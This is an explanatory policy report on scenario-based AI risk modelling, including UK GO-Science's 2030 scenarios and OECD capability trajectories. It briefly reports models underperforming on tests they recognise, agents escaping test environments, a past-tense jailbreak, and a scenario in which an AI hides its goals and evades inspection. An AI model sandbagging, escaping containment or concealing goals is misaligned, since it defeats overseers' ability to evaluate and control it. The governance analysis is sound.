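# Scenario-Based Risk Modelling and Governance Protocols for General-Purpose AI: The Methods of Government Institutes

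## What scenarios, risk models and governance protocols are

Scenario-based risk modelling is a way to prepare for harm before it happens. Analysts describe how a future might unfold or how an accident might come about, judge how likely and how bad each step would be, and decide in advance what to do. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have worked this way for decades, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) credits the practice with part of those industries' gains in safety. Governments now apply the method to general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

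### Why the risks of general-purpose AI are hard to list

A general-purpose model has no single job. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats this as the difference between frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and conventional tools. The skill that produces ordinary software also produces malware. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that summarises biology papers for a student can do the same for someone planning an attack. Products in healthcare, finance and education also rely on a small number of models, so a single fault can appear in all of them at once.

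Developers also cannot say with confidence what a new model will be able to do. Training adjusts billions of numerical values until the model does well at some measurable task, often predicting the next word of a text. That task overlaps only partly with the developers' goal of an accurate and helpful assistant. Developers do not assemble the model from parts with known functions, so no blueprint shows whether it has a dangerous ability, and people have to find out by testing.

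Test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They cite a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. In other work, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Testers can only try the tricks that somebody has thought of. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have scored below their true ability.

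Analysts also have few AI disasters to count. Touzet and colleagues note that historical data are missing for new AI capabilities, and often for the same crimes committed without AI, so analysts may lack even a baseline. The Commons committee lists recent incidents, including AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. But analysts cannot derive a yearly rate from a few incidents involving models that developers soon replace.

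This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" for a government. Acting early may fix a useless or harmful rule in place, but the harm may come first if the government waits for proof. Major laws take years to write, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Risk has a fairly exact meaning in safety engineering. Touzet and colleagues use the definition from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who broke risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. People can calculate a risk when they know all three well enough.

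Suppose a city's engineers conclude from a long run of river readings that a flood of a certain height has a 1% chance of occurring in any year and would do £200 million of damage. The expected loss is £2 million a year, so a wall that stops the flood and costs £1 million a year is worth building. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood during a thirty-year mortgage is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰).

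Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. The same city faces it when it plans for 2070. Nobody knows how rainfall will change, how many people will live on the flood plain, or whether the upstream district will pave over its fields. Extra data may not help much. Touzet and colleagues separate estimation error from approximation error. Estimation error comes from having too small a sample and shrinks as the sample grows, while approximation error comes from a model that simplifies the world in the wrong way. Another century of readings would give a more precise estimate of how the river behaved in the past, but would not correct a model that wrongly assumes it will behave the same way in 2070.

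Unlike the risk from a river, AI risk can involve an opponent who adapts. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI filter that catches phishing emails. Attackers learn from their failures, so their attacks are not independent draws from the same pool, and the filter's past success rate overstates its future one.

Most problems with general-purpose AI mix the two conditions. Investigators may one day count enough cases of a common type of AI-assisted fraud to price the risk. The course of the technology itself is less certain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will have stalled near the level of early 2026, slowed, continued at the same pace or sped up dramatically. Touzet and colleagues favour numerical estimates even where knowledge is poor, because a stated range shows how unsure the experts are. They also warn that people trust precise-looking figures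 too readily. Their argument for using numbers is stronger for one well-described chain of events than for the future of an industry.

### Exploratory, risk and exercise scenarios

"Scenario" has at least three meanings in this field, and officials who confuse them can draw the wrong lesson from good work. The city on the river needs all three kinds of scenario.

An *exploratory scenario* is a coherent account of a possible future, usually with no probability attached. The city's planners might write one in which storms grow heavier and new estates cover the flood plain, one in which the population shrinks and there is no money to maintain the walls, and one in which the rain hardly changes but the sea rises at the river's mouth. They then test each policy against each future. A taller wall does well in the first but decays in the second. A ban on basement flats near the river costs little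 and helps in all three, so the planners can recommend it without predicting which future will occur. The scenarios are not forecasts, so they have not failed if two of the three never happen.

A *risk scenario* is much narrower. It follows one chain of events from a source of danger to a harm. For example, heavy rain falls on ground that is already soaked, the river rises, the pumping station loses mains power, its generator does not start, and an underpass floods while cars are still in it. Touzet and colleagues want such a chain to name the initial hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points at which a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. An engineer can check each link, for instance by starting the generator. When the chain includes a person who intends harm, the exercise is called threat modelling, and the analyst also needs a *threat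 profile*, which describes who the attacker is, what resources they have, what route they would take and what they want to achieve.

An *exercise scenario* is a script for a rehearsal. A flood script might begin at three in the morning, when the upstream gauge has stopped reporting and the fire chief wants to know within twenty minutes whether to evacuate the hospital. In a *table-top exercise*, officials work through their decisions around a table while an organiser gives them more bad news. This can reveal that two departments each believed the other had authority to close the bridge. The script must be believable but need not be likely, and handling the exercise well is no evidence that the flood won't happen.

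### From a scenario to an action

A *risk model* combines a risk scenario with estimates of how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be. Touzet and colleagues insist on both the scenario and the estimates, because the scenario reveals routes to harm that estimates alone would miss, and the estimates provide a basis for choosing between safeguards such as a new generator and a new wall. The estimates may be words, scores or probabilities. Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats, plots pandemics, cyberattacks and other emergencies on a grid of likelihood and impact.

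A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a stated action must follow. In the city it might be 4.2 metres on the gauge at the old bridge, because the risk model showed that above this height the underpass floods within the hour. The city uses the water level to judge the danger to people in cars, so somebody has to keep checking that it is still a reliable guide. If the upstream district does pave its fields, the water will come faster and 4.2 metres will leave too little time to act, even though the gauge is still accurate.

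AI thresholds have the same weakness, but more severely. Most published assessments measure what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, and so an input to the risk model rather than its result. The harm also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and what defences are in place. Some rules estimate capability from the computing power used in training. Bengio and colleagues note that this has become less reliable, since developers can now improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

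A *governance protocol* is the written procedure around the threshold. It specifies what officials or developers assess, which finding triggers which action, and who decides. A short example is "At 4.2 metres the duty engineer closes the underpass; at 4.8 the mayor decides on evacuation". AI companies call many of their protocols "if-then commitments". Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set, and what happens once a model crosses one.

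A case from 2025 shows the path from a risk scenario to safeguards. In the scenario, a person without training used a model to help develop a biological weapon. Developers identified the step where the model might make a difference and built *capability evaluations* for it, which are tests of what a model can do, often run before release. They needed to know the *uplift*, or how much more a novice could achieve with the model than with the tools already available. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies could not rule out meaningful help and released their models with extra safeguards.

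The outcome depended on the phrase "could not rule out". If the companies had required proof that the model helps, the same results would have triggered nothing. Whoever words the threshold also decides who bears the burden when the evidence is inconclusive, and for AI the developer has often written it. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to validate a developer's decision about acceptable risk before a release.

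### Three tools from safety engineering

Analysts usually develop risk scenarios using existing methods. Touzet and colleagues describe several techniques from older industries, three of which matter most for the cases that follow.

A *fault tree* starts from the accident and works back to its causes. The analyst writes "underpass floods with cars inside" at the top and the possible causes below it, joined by AND or OR. For example, the pumps stop if the mains fail AND the generator fails. The analyst then looks for the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the accident. If the generator is in the basement, the water that cuts the mains will also flood the generator, so a single cause disables both power sources.

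An *event tree* starts from an initial event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. In an example by Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks and, if they do not, whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

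*STPA*, or systems-theoretic process analysis, examines accidents that can happen without any single part breaking. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give instructions and receive feedback, then looks for instructions that would be unsafe in context and for feedback that is missing or late. Touzet and colleagues apply it to a chatbot whose outputs pass through an automatic policy filter, overseen by a human team. In their example, the filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, and the human override arrives too late.

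Fault trees and event trees are limited because an analyst must first name the accident or the opening event. STPA widens the search, but the analyst still has to diagram the system and decide which losses to consider. The UK's AI Security Institute uses fault trees and STPA to decide what to test.

### Which bodies can advise, test or enforce

A protocol's force depends on the powers of the body behind it, and these vary widely among the public bodies in this field. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does policy research for its mostly wealthy member countries, has written scenarios for AI progress to 2030. It can advise, but it cannot require a company to do anything.

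Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the government that gives advice and tests AI systems. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding document, gave it the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Its advice reaches the top of government. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that the institute cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model and relies on goodwill. The Commons committee adds that Britain has no defined risk thresholds for frontier AI and no adequate power to halt a deployment.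 Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, recommends thresholds but has no authority to impose them. Binding orders come from government regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration of China. The laboratory wrote version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, and the reference list of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates that version to July 2026.

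The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose models and can enforce their duties under the AI Act. Those duties began in 2025, but the Commission could investigate and punish breaches only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It may now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model taken off the market (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

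Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. It is less clear whether the Office has enough staff to follow them up. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

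## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) produces Britain's exploratory scenarios for AI. It supports the government's chief scientific adviser and helps departments think about the future, but it cannot inspect models or fine companies. In 2023 it quickly built a first set of five scenarios to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain held that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025. Fourteen months later, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it.

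The office wants the new scenarios to be a "shared baseline" for the whole government. Without one, the Treasury could forecast tax revenue assuming slow AI progress while the health department plans its workforce assuming fast progress, and neither would notice the conflict.

### How GO-Science made the first set

The team first looked for factors that would matter a great deal to AI by 2030 and that nobody could forecast with confidence. Through desk research and workshops, it found 27, including the supply of chips and the level of global conflict. It grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI is, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed to the workshops and reviews.

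For each uncertainty, the team described two extreme outcomes that still seemed plausible for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and responds only when a person calls on it. At the high end, an early artificial general intelligence, able to do most mental tasks at least as well as a human, sets its own goals and improves itself. GO-Science conceded that such two-ended axes are "unrealistically binary". The simplification was practical because two outcomes on each of five axes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, few enough for a group of people to sort.

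The team sorted them using *morphological analysis*, a technique for problems with many connected variables that can't be expressed as an equation. Analysts list the possible states of each variable, then check whether each pair of states could be true at the same time. They keep a combination only if all its pairs are possible. For example, if they decided that AI of low capability could not also be in heavy use throughout the economy, they would rule out 8 of the 32 combinations, because that pair can occur with any of the 2³ = 8 combinations of states on the other three axes.

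Five axes with two ends each give 40 pairs of ends from different axes to check. The checks cut the list from 32 combinations to 13, so at least three pairs must have failed, but the method chapter does not list them. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the selection or see which futures the experts rejected as incoherent.

Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five that seemed most diverse and interesting, without considering likelihood. The drafters turned the five into stories, put back the detail that the axes had removed, and scored each story from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, capable but erratic open-source models cause accidents and help criminals. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, technology firms automate jobs amid a public backlash. In *AI "Wild West"*, authorities cannot keep up with the number of different systems, some built for malicious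 use. In *Advanced AI on a Knife Edge*, one system is so general that nobody can test it in all its uses. In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slow and investors move on.

The office also had a research company, Thinks, discuss the scenarios with 32 members of the public. They liked *AI Disappoints* best. One of them explained that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". GO-Science admitted that the exercise was smaller and faster than it should have been. The result was still awkward for a government that hopes to gain from AI, because the participants were least frightened by the future that investors would regard as a failure.

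### The 2026 revision

AI soon passed the low end of the capability axis. A scenario in which AI only answers when called on would have described systems less capable than those companies were already selling. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a person, rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

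The office revised the set with the AI Security Institute and the then Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The team kept most of the framework but separated labour displacement from adoption, because how many people use AI and what happens to their jobs are different questions. It moved constraints such as shortages of chips and data into the capability axis and rewrote the evidence behind every axis. Each axis now has a five-point scale relative to what seems plausible for 2030, so a 1 on capability still means AI far better than that of 2026, and a 5 on security still leaves some malicious use.

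| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good. A 5 on labour displacement means AI replaces large numbers of workers, and a 5 on distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford their systems.

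In *Slow Burn*, AI progress slows after 2028 and falling AI share prices weaken the economy. Firms adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. In *Open Frontier*, AI is equally capable, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have nearly caught up with companies' private ones. Businesses benefit from cheap AI, but so do criminals, who run automated cyberattacks that last for weeks. Operators also occasionally lose control of their own systems.

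*Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* also form a pair. In both, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. In *Augmented Growth*, people still direct and check the work, about half of businesses have adopted AI, and Britain's economy booms. In *Transformation Economy*, two American companies hold nearly the whole market and firms replace staff outright. Unemployment rises to recession levels, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves the country.

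*Take-Off* begins in 2029, after AI has started to automate AI research. The leading system outperforms experts at almost all mental tasks. During training it acquired goals that it hides while gaining control of critical systems. Its American operators dismiss warnings because China is close behind.

The paired scenarios are the most instructive part of the design. Two futures with the same AI capability score leave Britain either prospering or in trouble, depending on ownership, the pace of adoption and international agreements. A government has more influence over these factors than over the speed of research.

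The five scenarios cover very few of the 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations that six axes with five points each allow. Testing pairs of points would save much of the work of checking these, because there are only 375 pairs and each rejected pair would rule out 625 combinations. GO-Science says it used the same method as before, but it describes the elimination and the vote only for the 2023 set.

The scenarios omit some important possibilities. Only *Take-Off* scores above 3 on capability, and it scores 1 on security, so no scenario shows AI that surpasses experts and also does what its operators want, which a labour ministry might well want to plan for. Nor does any scenario combine very capable AI with low adoption. GO-Science acknowledges this second gap as a limitation, and the first set did include such a scenario, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, which scored 5 on capability and 2 on use. Progress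 also doesn't stop in any scenario, though Bengio and colleagues had considered that plausible at the start of 2026. This last omission now looks justified, because newer models have already passed the level of early 2026.

### What changed between the two sets

An annex to the 2026 report matches each new scenario with its closest predecessor. *Slow Burn* succeeds *AI Disappoints*. GO-Science changed the name because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. *Open Frontier* succeeds *AI "Wild West"*, with more attention to the benefits of open models. *Take-Off* succeeds *Knife Edge* and also incorporates *Unpredictable Advanced AI*. That merger made room for *Augmented Growth*, the only scenario with entirely new themes.

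Other changes look more like corrections. The first version of *AI Disrupts the Workforce* scored only 3 on use. Its successor, *Transformation Economy*, scores 5 on adoption, because AI cannot displace workers on a large scale until many firms have adopted it. *Knife Edge* scored 4 on safety although its central system might be impossible to evaluate. Its successor, *Take-Off*, scores 1. Progress in AI between 2023 and 2026 did not cause either inconsistency. Both remained after a process involving more than 70 experts, which suggests that a large panel does not guarantee consistency once the drafters start adding detail to the approved combinations.

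The capability scores in the two sets of scenarios can't be compared directly because the scale changed. The low end used to be a gradually improving chatbot, and is now a system that automates many digital tasks but falls short on long, open-ended ones. The drop from 3 in *AI "Wild West"* to 1 in *Open Frontier* therefore doesn't show that the office expects less of the technology. Officials who based a plan on the old scores need to compare the scenarios themselves instead of the numbers.

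The annex also gives *Slow Burn* the wrong score for access, listing it as 2, up from 1 in the first set, when the scenario itself has a 3. The error hardly affects the story, but it is unfortunate in a document meant as a common reference for many departments.

### Backcasting, stress testing and shocks

Reading the scenarios changes nothing by itself, so GO-Science supplies three exercises with templates and steps.

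*Backcasting* starts from a future that officials want and works back to the present. A team writes a short description of its preferred 2030, then repeatedly asks what must have happened just before, until it reaches something it could do this year. The team separates the steps it controls from those it can only influence. Working backwards is supposed to stop people from treating today's conditions as permanent.

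Suppose the health service wants every hospital to be able, by 2030, to change its AI supplier within a month. Contracts signed in 2029 must then give hospitals the right to take their data with them. Suppliers must have agreed on a common data format by 2028, so negotiations have to start in 2027. The team can choose one ideal future or look for outcomes it could achieve in each of the five scenarios. The second approach suits a country of Britain's size, which cannot decide how capable AI becomes or who builds it. Both approaches require somebody to decide which future is preferable, and the 32 members of the public might not have agreed with the officials.

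In *policy stress testing*, officials test one proposal against all five scenarios. They ask what would make it easier or harder to carry out, whether people in 2030 would call it a success, who would gain and lose, and what the government should start, stop or change now. They record the answers in a grid and finally look for actions that recur.

The power to inspect foreign AI companies, which the British government proposed in October 2026, shows how a policy's value can vary between scenarios. In *Slow Burn*, inspectors could do their work but would prevent little harm that ordinary defences would not. Inspection would be less effective in *Open Frontier*, because criminals can download a model and remove its safeguards after its developer has passed. In *Augmented Growth*, allies share safety standards but struggle to confirm who complies, so inspection would help check compliance. In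 *Transformation Economy*, Britain would have only two companies to inspect, but it would depend on both and have little leverage over them. In *Take-Off*, Britain gets limited access to the leading system months late, and a system that hides its goals might pass inspection anyway. After comparing the scenarios, an official might keep the proposal but add a plan for open-weight models and seek an agreement with Washington on early access.

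The third exercise tests a plan against *shocks*, events that officials consider unlikely but that would do a lot of damage or change the direction of events. GO-Science distinguishes three types:

- A policy that officials expect to work may fail. Government and companies might agree on safety checks, for instance, and then find that nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses.
- A trend that they expect to continue may stop. Large technology companies usually catch up when a rival gets ahead, but one day they might not.
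- Something that they do not expect may happen, such as worldwide support for common safety standards.

The office carried these examples over from the first report, and the last is now dated because one of the main scenarios, *Augmented Growth*, includes something close to it, shared international safety standards with which some countries only partly comply. Losing access to foreign models would be a more useful shock, since the high-adoption scenarios assume that Britain keeps it, according to the evidence annex. A department that depends on those models could ask what it would do in the week after losing them.

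### How the health department adapted the scenarios

The scenarios are deliberately broad, and GO-Science expects each department to work out what they would mean in its own field. The one case it describes in detail is the Department of Health and Social Care, which used the scenarios to examine its existing strategies.

The department first treated high AI capability as a given, reasoning that the health system's problem is how to deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI, rather than whether such AI will exist. It then restated the other uncertainties in its own terms. On access, it asked whether hospitals have the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and whom that makes them depend on. On security, it asked how to control risk without making Britain less competitive. On adoption, it asked whether using AI would build up national skills or tie the health service to one supplier's platform.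 On global cooperation, it asked whether Britain would build its AI or buy it.

Next it chose *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, extended each beyond its original horizon, and compared their effects on the health and care systems, patients, staff and equity. Finally it interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, officials and people from the AI sector. Analysts removed the names from the transcripts, sorted the answers by theme and used them to refine the scenarios.

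This was a sensible way to make a general tool specific, and the interviews gave people who know hospitals a chance to object. But using only three scenarios left out some of the hardest tests. A health service that had paid for rapid automation would be in most trouble in *Slow Burn*, where public opposition deters the use of AI in healthcare and the systems still need regular human intervention. *Open Frontier* was the only scenario with plentiful alternatives to the big suppliers, and it also features frequent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. By dropping it, the department examined its concern about dependence on a supplier only in futures where distribution scores 3 or less.

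A department that ignores the slow path may lose little on the technical side, because even the lowest capability score means AI much better than today's. But the scenarios also vary in adoption, distribution and security, and the department lost some of that variation when it dropped the slow path. It could have kept its assumption of high capability and written a fourth scenario in which hospitals or patients reject very capable AI.

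### The case for and against leaving out probabilities

The health department treated high capability as given, which was a judgement about likelihood that GO-Science had declined to make. The likelihood of each scenario is outside the 2026 report's scope. GO-Science argues that neither more data nor calculation can resolve deep uncertainty. It adds that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so the future may combine parts of several, or begin as *Slow Burn* and turn into something else.

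The point about overlap is strong, because probabilities must add up to 100% across outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility, and five illustrative stories do neither. Every added detail also makes a story less likely. *Slow Burn* includes a market correction in 2028, and a correction in 2029 instead would make it false as written but no less useful. If all 15,625 combinations of scores were equally likely, the chosen five would together have a probability of about 0.03%. A probability for a whole story would mean very little, and it might lead a busy minister to read only the story rated most likely.

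But the argument doesn't apply to everything in the report. The scenarios rest on three trajectories, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off by 2030. These do exclude one another, and experts could give a range for each, as well as for single questions such as whether open-weight models will stay within six months of the best private ones. The claim that data cannot help is also too strong, since the office rewrote its scenarios in response to new data.

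A user who must set priorities pays for the missing numbers. Cheap measures that help in every scenario don't require any odds, but expensive ones that help in only some do. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £200 million and would save £1 billion if AI displaced workers on the scale of *Transformation Economy* or *Take-Off*, and nothing otherwise. It pays for itself if the chance of such displacement is above 20%:

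break-even probability = cost ÷ saving = 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%

The official only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 20%, but the scenarios don't help her determine that.

Because the scenarios have no stated odds, people are likely to count how many support a given action. GO-Science encourages this when it suggests giving priority to actions that are common to more than one scenario. Two of the five scenarios have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off, so a team that counts them is in effect using odds of 40%, 40% and 20%. Nobody chose those odds, which result from a selection that originally favoured variety and interest.

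The office also does not entirely avoid judging likelihood. One of its key findings is that the market for frontier AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". In *Open Frontier*, many companies and countries compete at the frontier. Readers can infer that the office considers this part of the scenario less likely than a concentrated market, but not how much less likely.

News is hard to use for the same reason. In July 2026, a month after the scenarios were published, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to the minister for AI, raised the incident in September. Operators lose control of AI systems in *Open Frontier*, and AI resists control in *Take-Off*, so a planner might wonder whether to give either scenario more weight after the incident. GO-Science tells departments to ask how they would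 know which future they were moving towards, but it leaves them to find the indicators and gives no initial probabilities to update.

The best compromise would be to leave the stories without numbers and publish rough ranges for the three trajectories and a few decisive questions. The ranges would be wide and experts would disagree about them, but this would still be better than each department making its own guess, often without realising it, when GO-Science has access to the specialists.

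### Scenarios without British policy

GO-Science also left new UK government policy out of every scenario so that officials could use the scenarios to test possible policies. If a scenario already included a British licensing law, for example, officials could not use it to see what difference such a law would make.

This rule made the first set of scenarios gloomy. Most of the experts thought that good outcomes would need government action, so GO-Science chose not to include a largely benign scenario. None of the five scored above 3 on global cooperation. A team could test whether its policy would limit the damage in a bad world, but could hardly test whether the policy would waste money in a good one. *Augmented Growth*, which scores 5 for both security and cooperation, partly fixes this.

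It does so by partly breaking the rule. In that scenario, the Five Eyes countries, including Britain, have set up shared safety standards with the EU. British citizens also enjoy transformed public services, which would be hard to achieve without decisions by the British government. A team using the scenario to test a proposal for international standards would already be assuming part of the proposal's success.

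The scenarios leave out British policy, although GO-Science itself called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. This makes it harder to compare policies, because the value of a new measure depends on the measures already in place. A scenario without British policy shows what a measure might achieve alone, and so can overstate what it would add to existing law. Departments could correct for this by testing each proposal twice, once in the original scenario and once with current and planned policies added. The second test would need frequent updating, which may be why a central office would rather leave it to others.

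### Evidence that the scenarios changed a decision

In the foreword to the 2026 report, the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that officials across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, and GO-Science describes regular demand for it. The report does not name a policy that a department dropped, delayed or redesigned as a result. The health department's case ends with sharper scenarios but reports no change of strategy. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news report on the launch, covers the intended uses and also gives no example of a changed decision.

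There is no public evidence that either set of scenarios altered a decision. Private evidence may exist, since departments seldom publish the advice that leads them to abandon an idea. Demand from officials is some evidence that the scenarios are useful, but officials may value a workshop because it gives them a common vocabulary or a break from their usual work. GO-Science could settle the question with little effort by asking each team to record its preferred option before and after a stress test, and publishing both answers once the policy is public.

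## The OECD's four paths for AI progress to 2030

GO-Science's stories vary six things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble in any one of them comes from the technology itself. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, vary only the pace of AI progress. The OECD published their working paper on 3 February 2026, with evidence up to October 2025. It does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. It describes four exploratory scenarios and compares each with an older technology:

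- In *Progress Stalls*, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025. It handles short, clearly defined tasks and needs detailed prompting and checking. Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots.
- In *Progress Slows*, AI completes tasks that would take a person hours or days, while people define the tasks and review important decisions. Researchers found many antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s, then far fewer.
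- In *Progress Continues*, AI does many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month, and people set the general direction. The comparison is with computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years for five decades.
- In *Progress Accelerates*, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategy. The cost of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate in a similar way.

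Like the British scenarios, these have no probabilities. They also do not specify who owns the technology or how many people use it. A labour ministry could use them to set the level of AI capability in a plan, but would have to add its own assumptions about employers and workers.

### How the OECD team chose the four paths

The team reviewed the research literature and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, eight from universities and one from Britain's AI Security Institute. It also used standard foresight methods, such as horizon scanning (a search for early signs of change) and driver mapping (a list of the forces that speed up or hold back a development). An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The team extrapolated from past trends as a supplement, to make the scenarios more concrete.

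The literature supported both fast and slow paths. The computing power used to train leading models had more than quadrupled every year since 2010, and supplies of electricity and chips seemed sufficient for this to continue until about 2030. But there was no guarantee that larger models would keep becoming more useful. Trials also gave conflicting evidence on whether AI could speed up its own development. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had helped them.

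The interviewees, a small and mostly academic group, expected performance in 2030 to match the two middle paths, *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues*. They had little confidence in these forecasts and considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The paper does not assign probabilities to the four paths.

### The nine capability indicators

Hobbs and colleagues describe each scenario using nine indicators that the OECD developed to compare AI with people. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The table shows the OECD's scores for the best AI of late 2024 alongside the scores for *Progress Continues* and for *Forgetful AI*, one of eight variants.

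| Capability | Late 2024 | Progress Continues, 2030 | Forgetful AI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Creativity | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 3 | 3 |

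Metacognition is the ability to check one's own reasoning and know what one doesn't know. Robotic intelligence is the ability to act independently in natural surroundings, which includes dealing with people and uncertainty.

The variants drop the main scenarios' assumption that capabilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. In *Forgetful AI*, models reason well but still cannot retain new skills after training, and databases and longer prompts don't make up for it. This variant scores a point lower on memory, and also on social interaction and problem solving, because both depend on remembering what happened earlier. An office could have such a system write a difficult report but would have to explain its filing rules again each time.

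*Progress Stalls* keeps every score at its late-2024 level. *Progress Slows* raises the scores for language, social interaction, problem solving and metacognition by one point each. *Progress Accelerates* raises every indicator to 5 except the two physical ones, which reach 4.

These scores are coarse judgements, and no formula connects them to test results. The paper labels the differences as changes "from 2025", but the baseline describes systems from late 2024. The scenario in which progress stalls is meant to preserve the AI of 2025, yet it has the scores of AI from a year earlier. Either that year of progress was too small to change any of the nine scores, or nobody had rescored the systems.

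### How the extrapolation works

The team's numerical projections use task length, a measure that METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and give the same tasks to a model. They then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's *50% time horizon* and *80% time horizon* are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

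GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. These figures measure how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually spends much less time on them. Success also varied among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

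If horizons double at a constant rate, the calculation is:

later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time)

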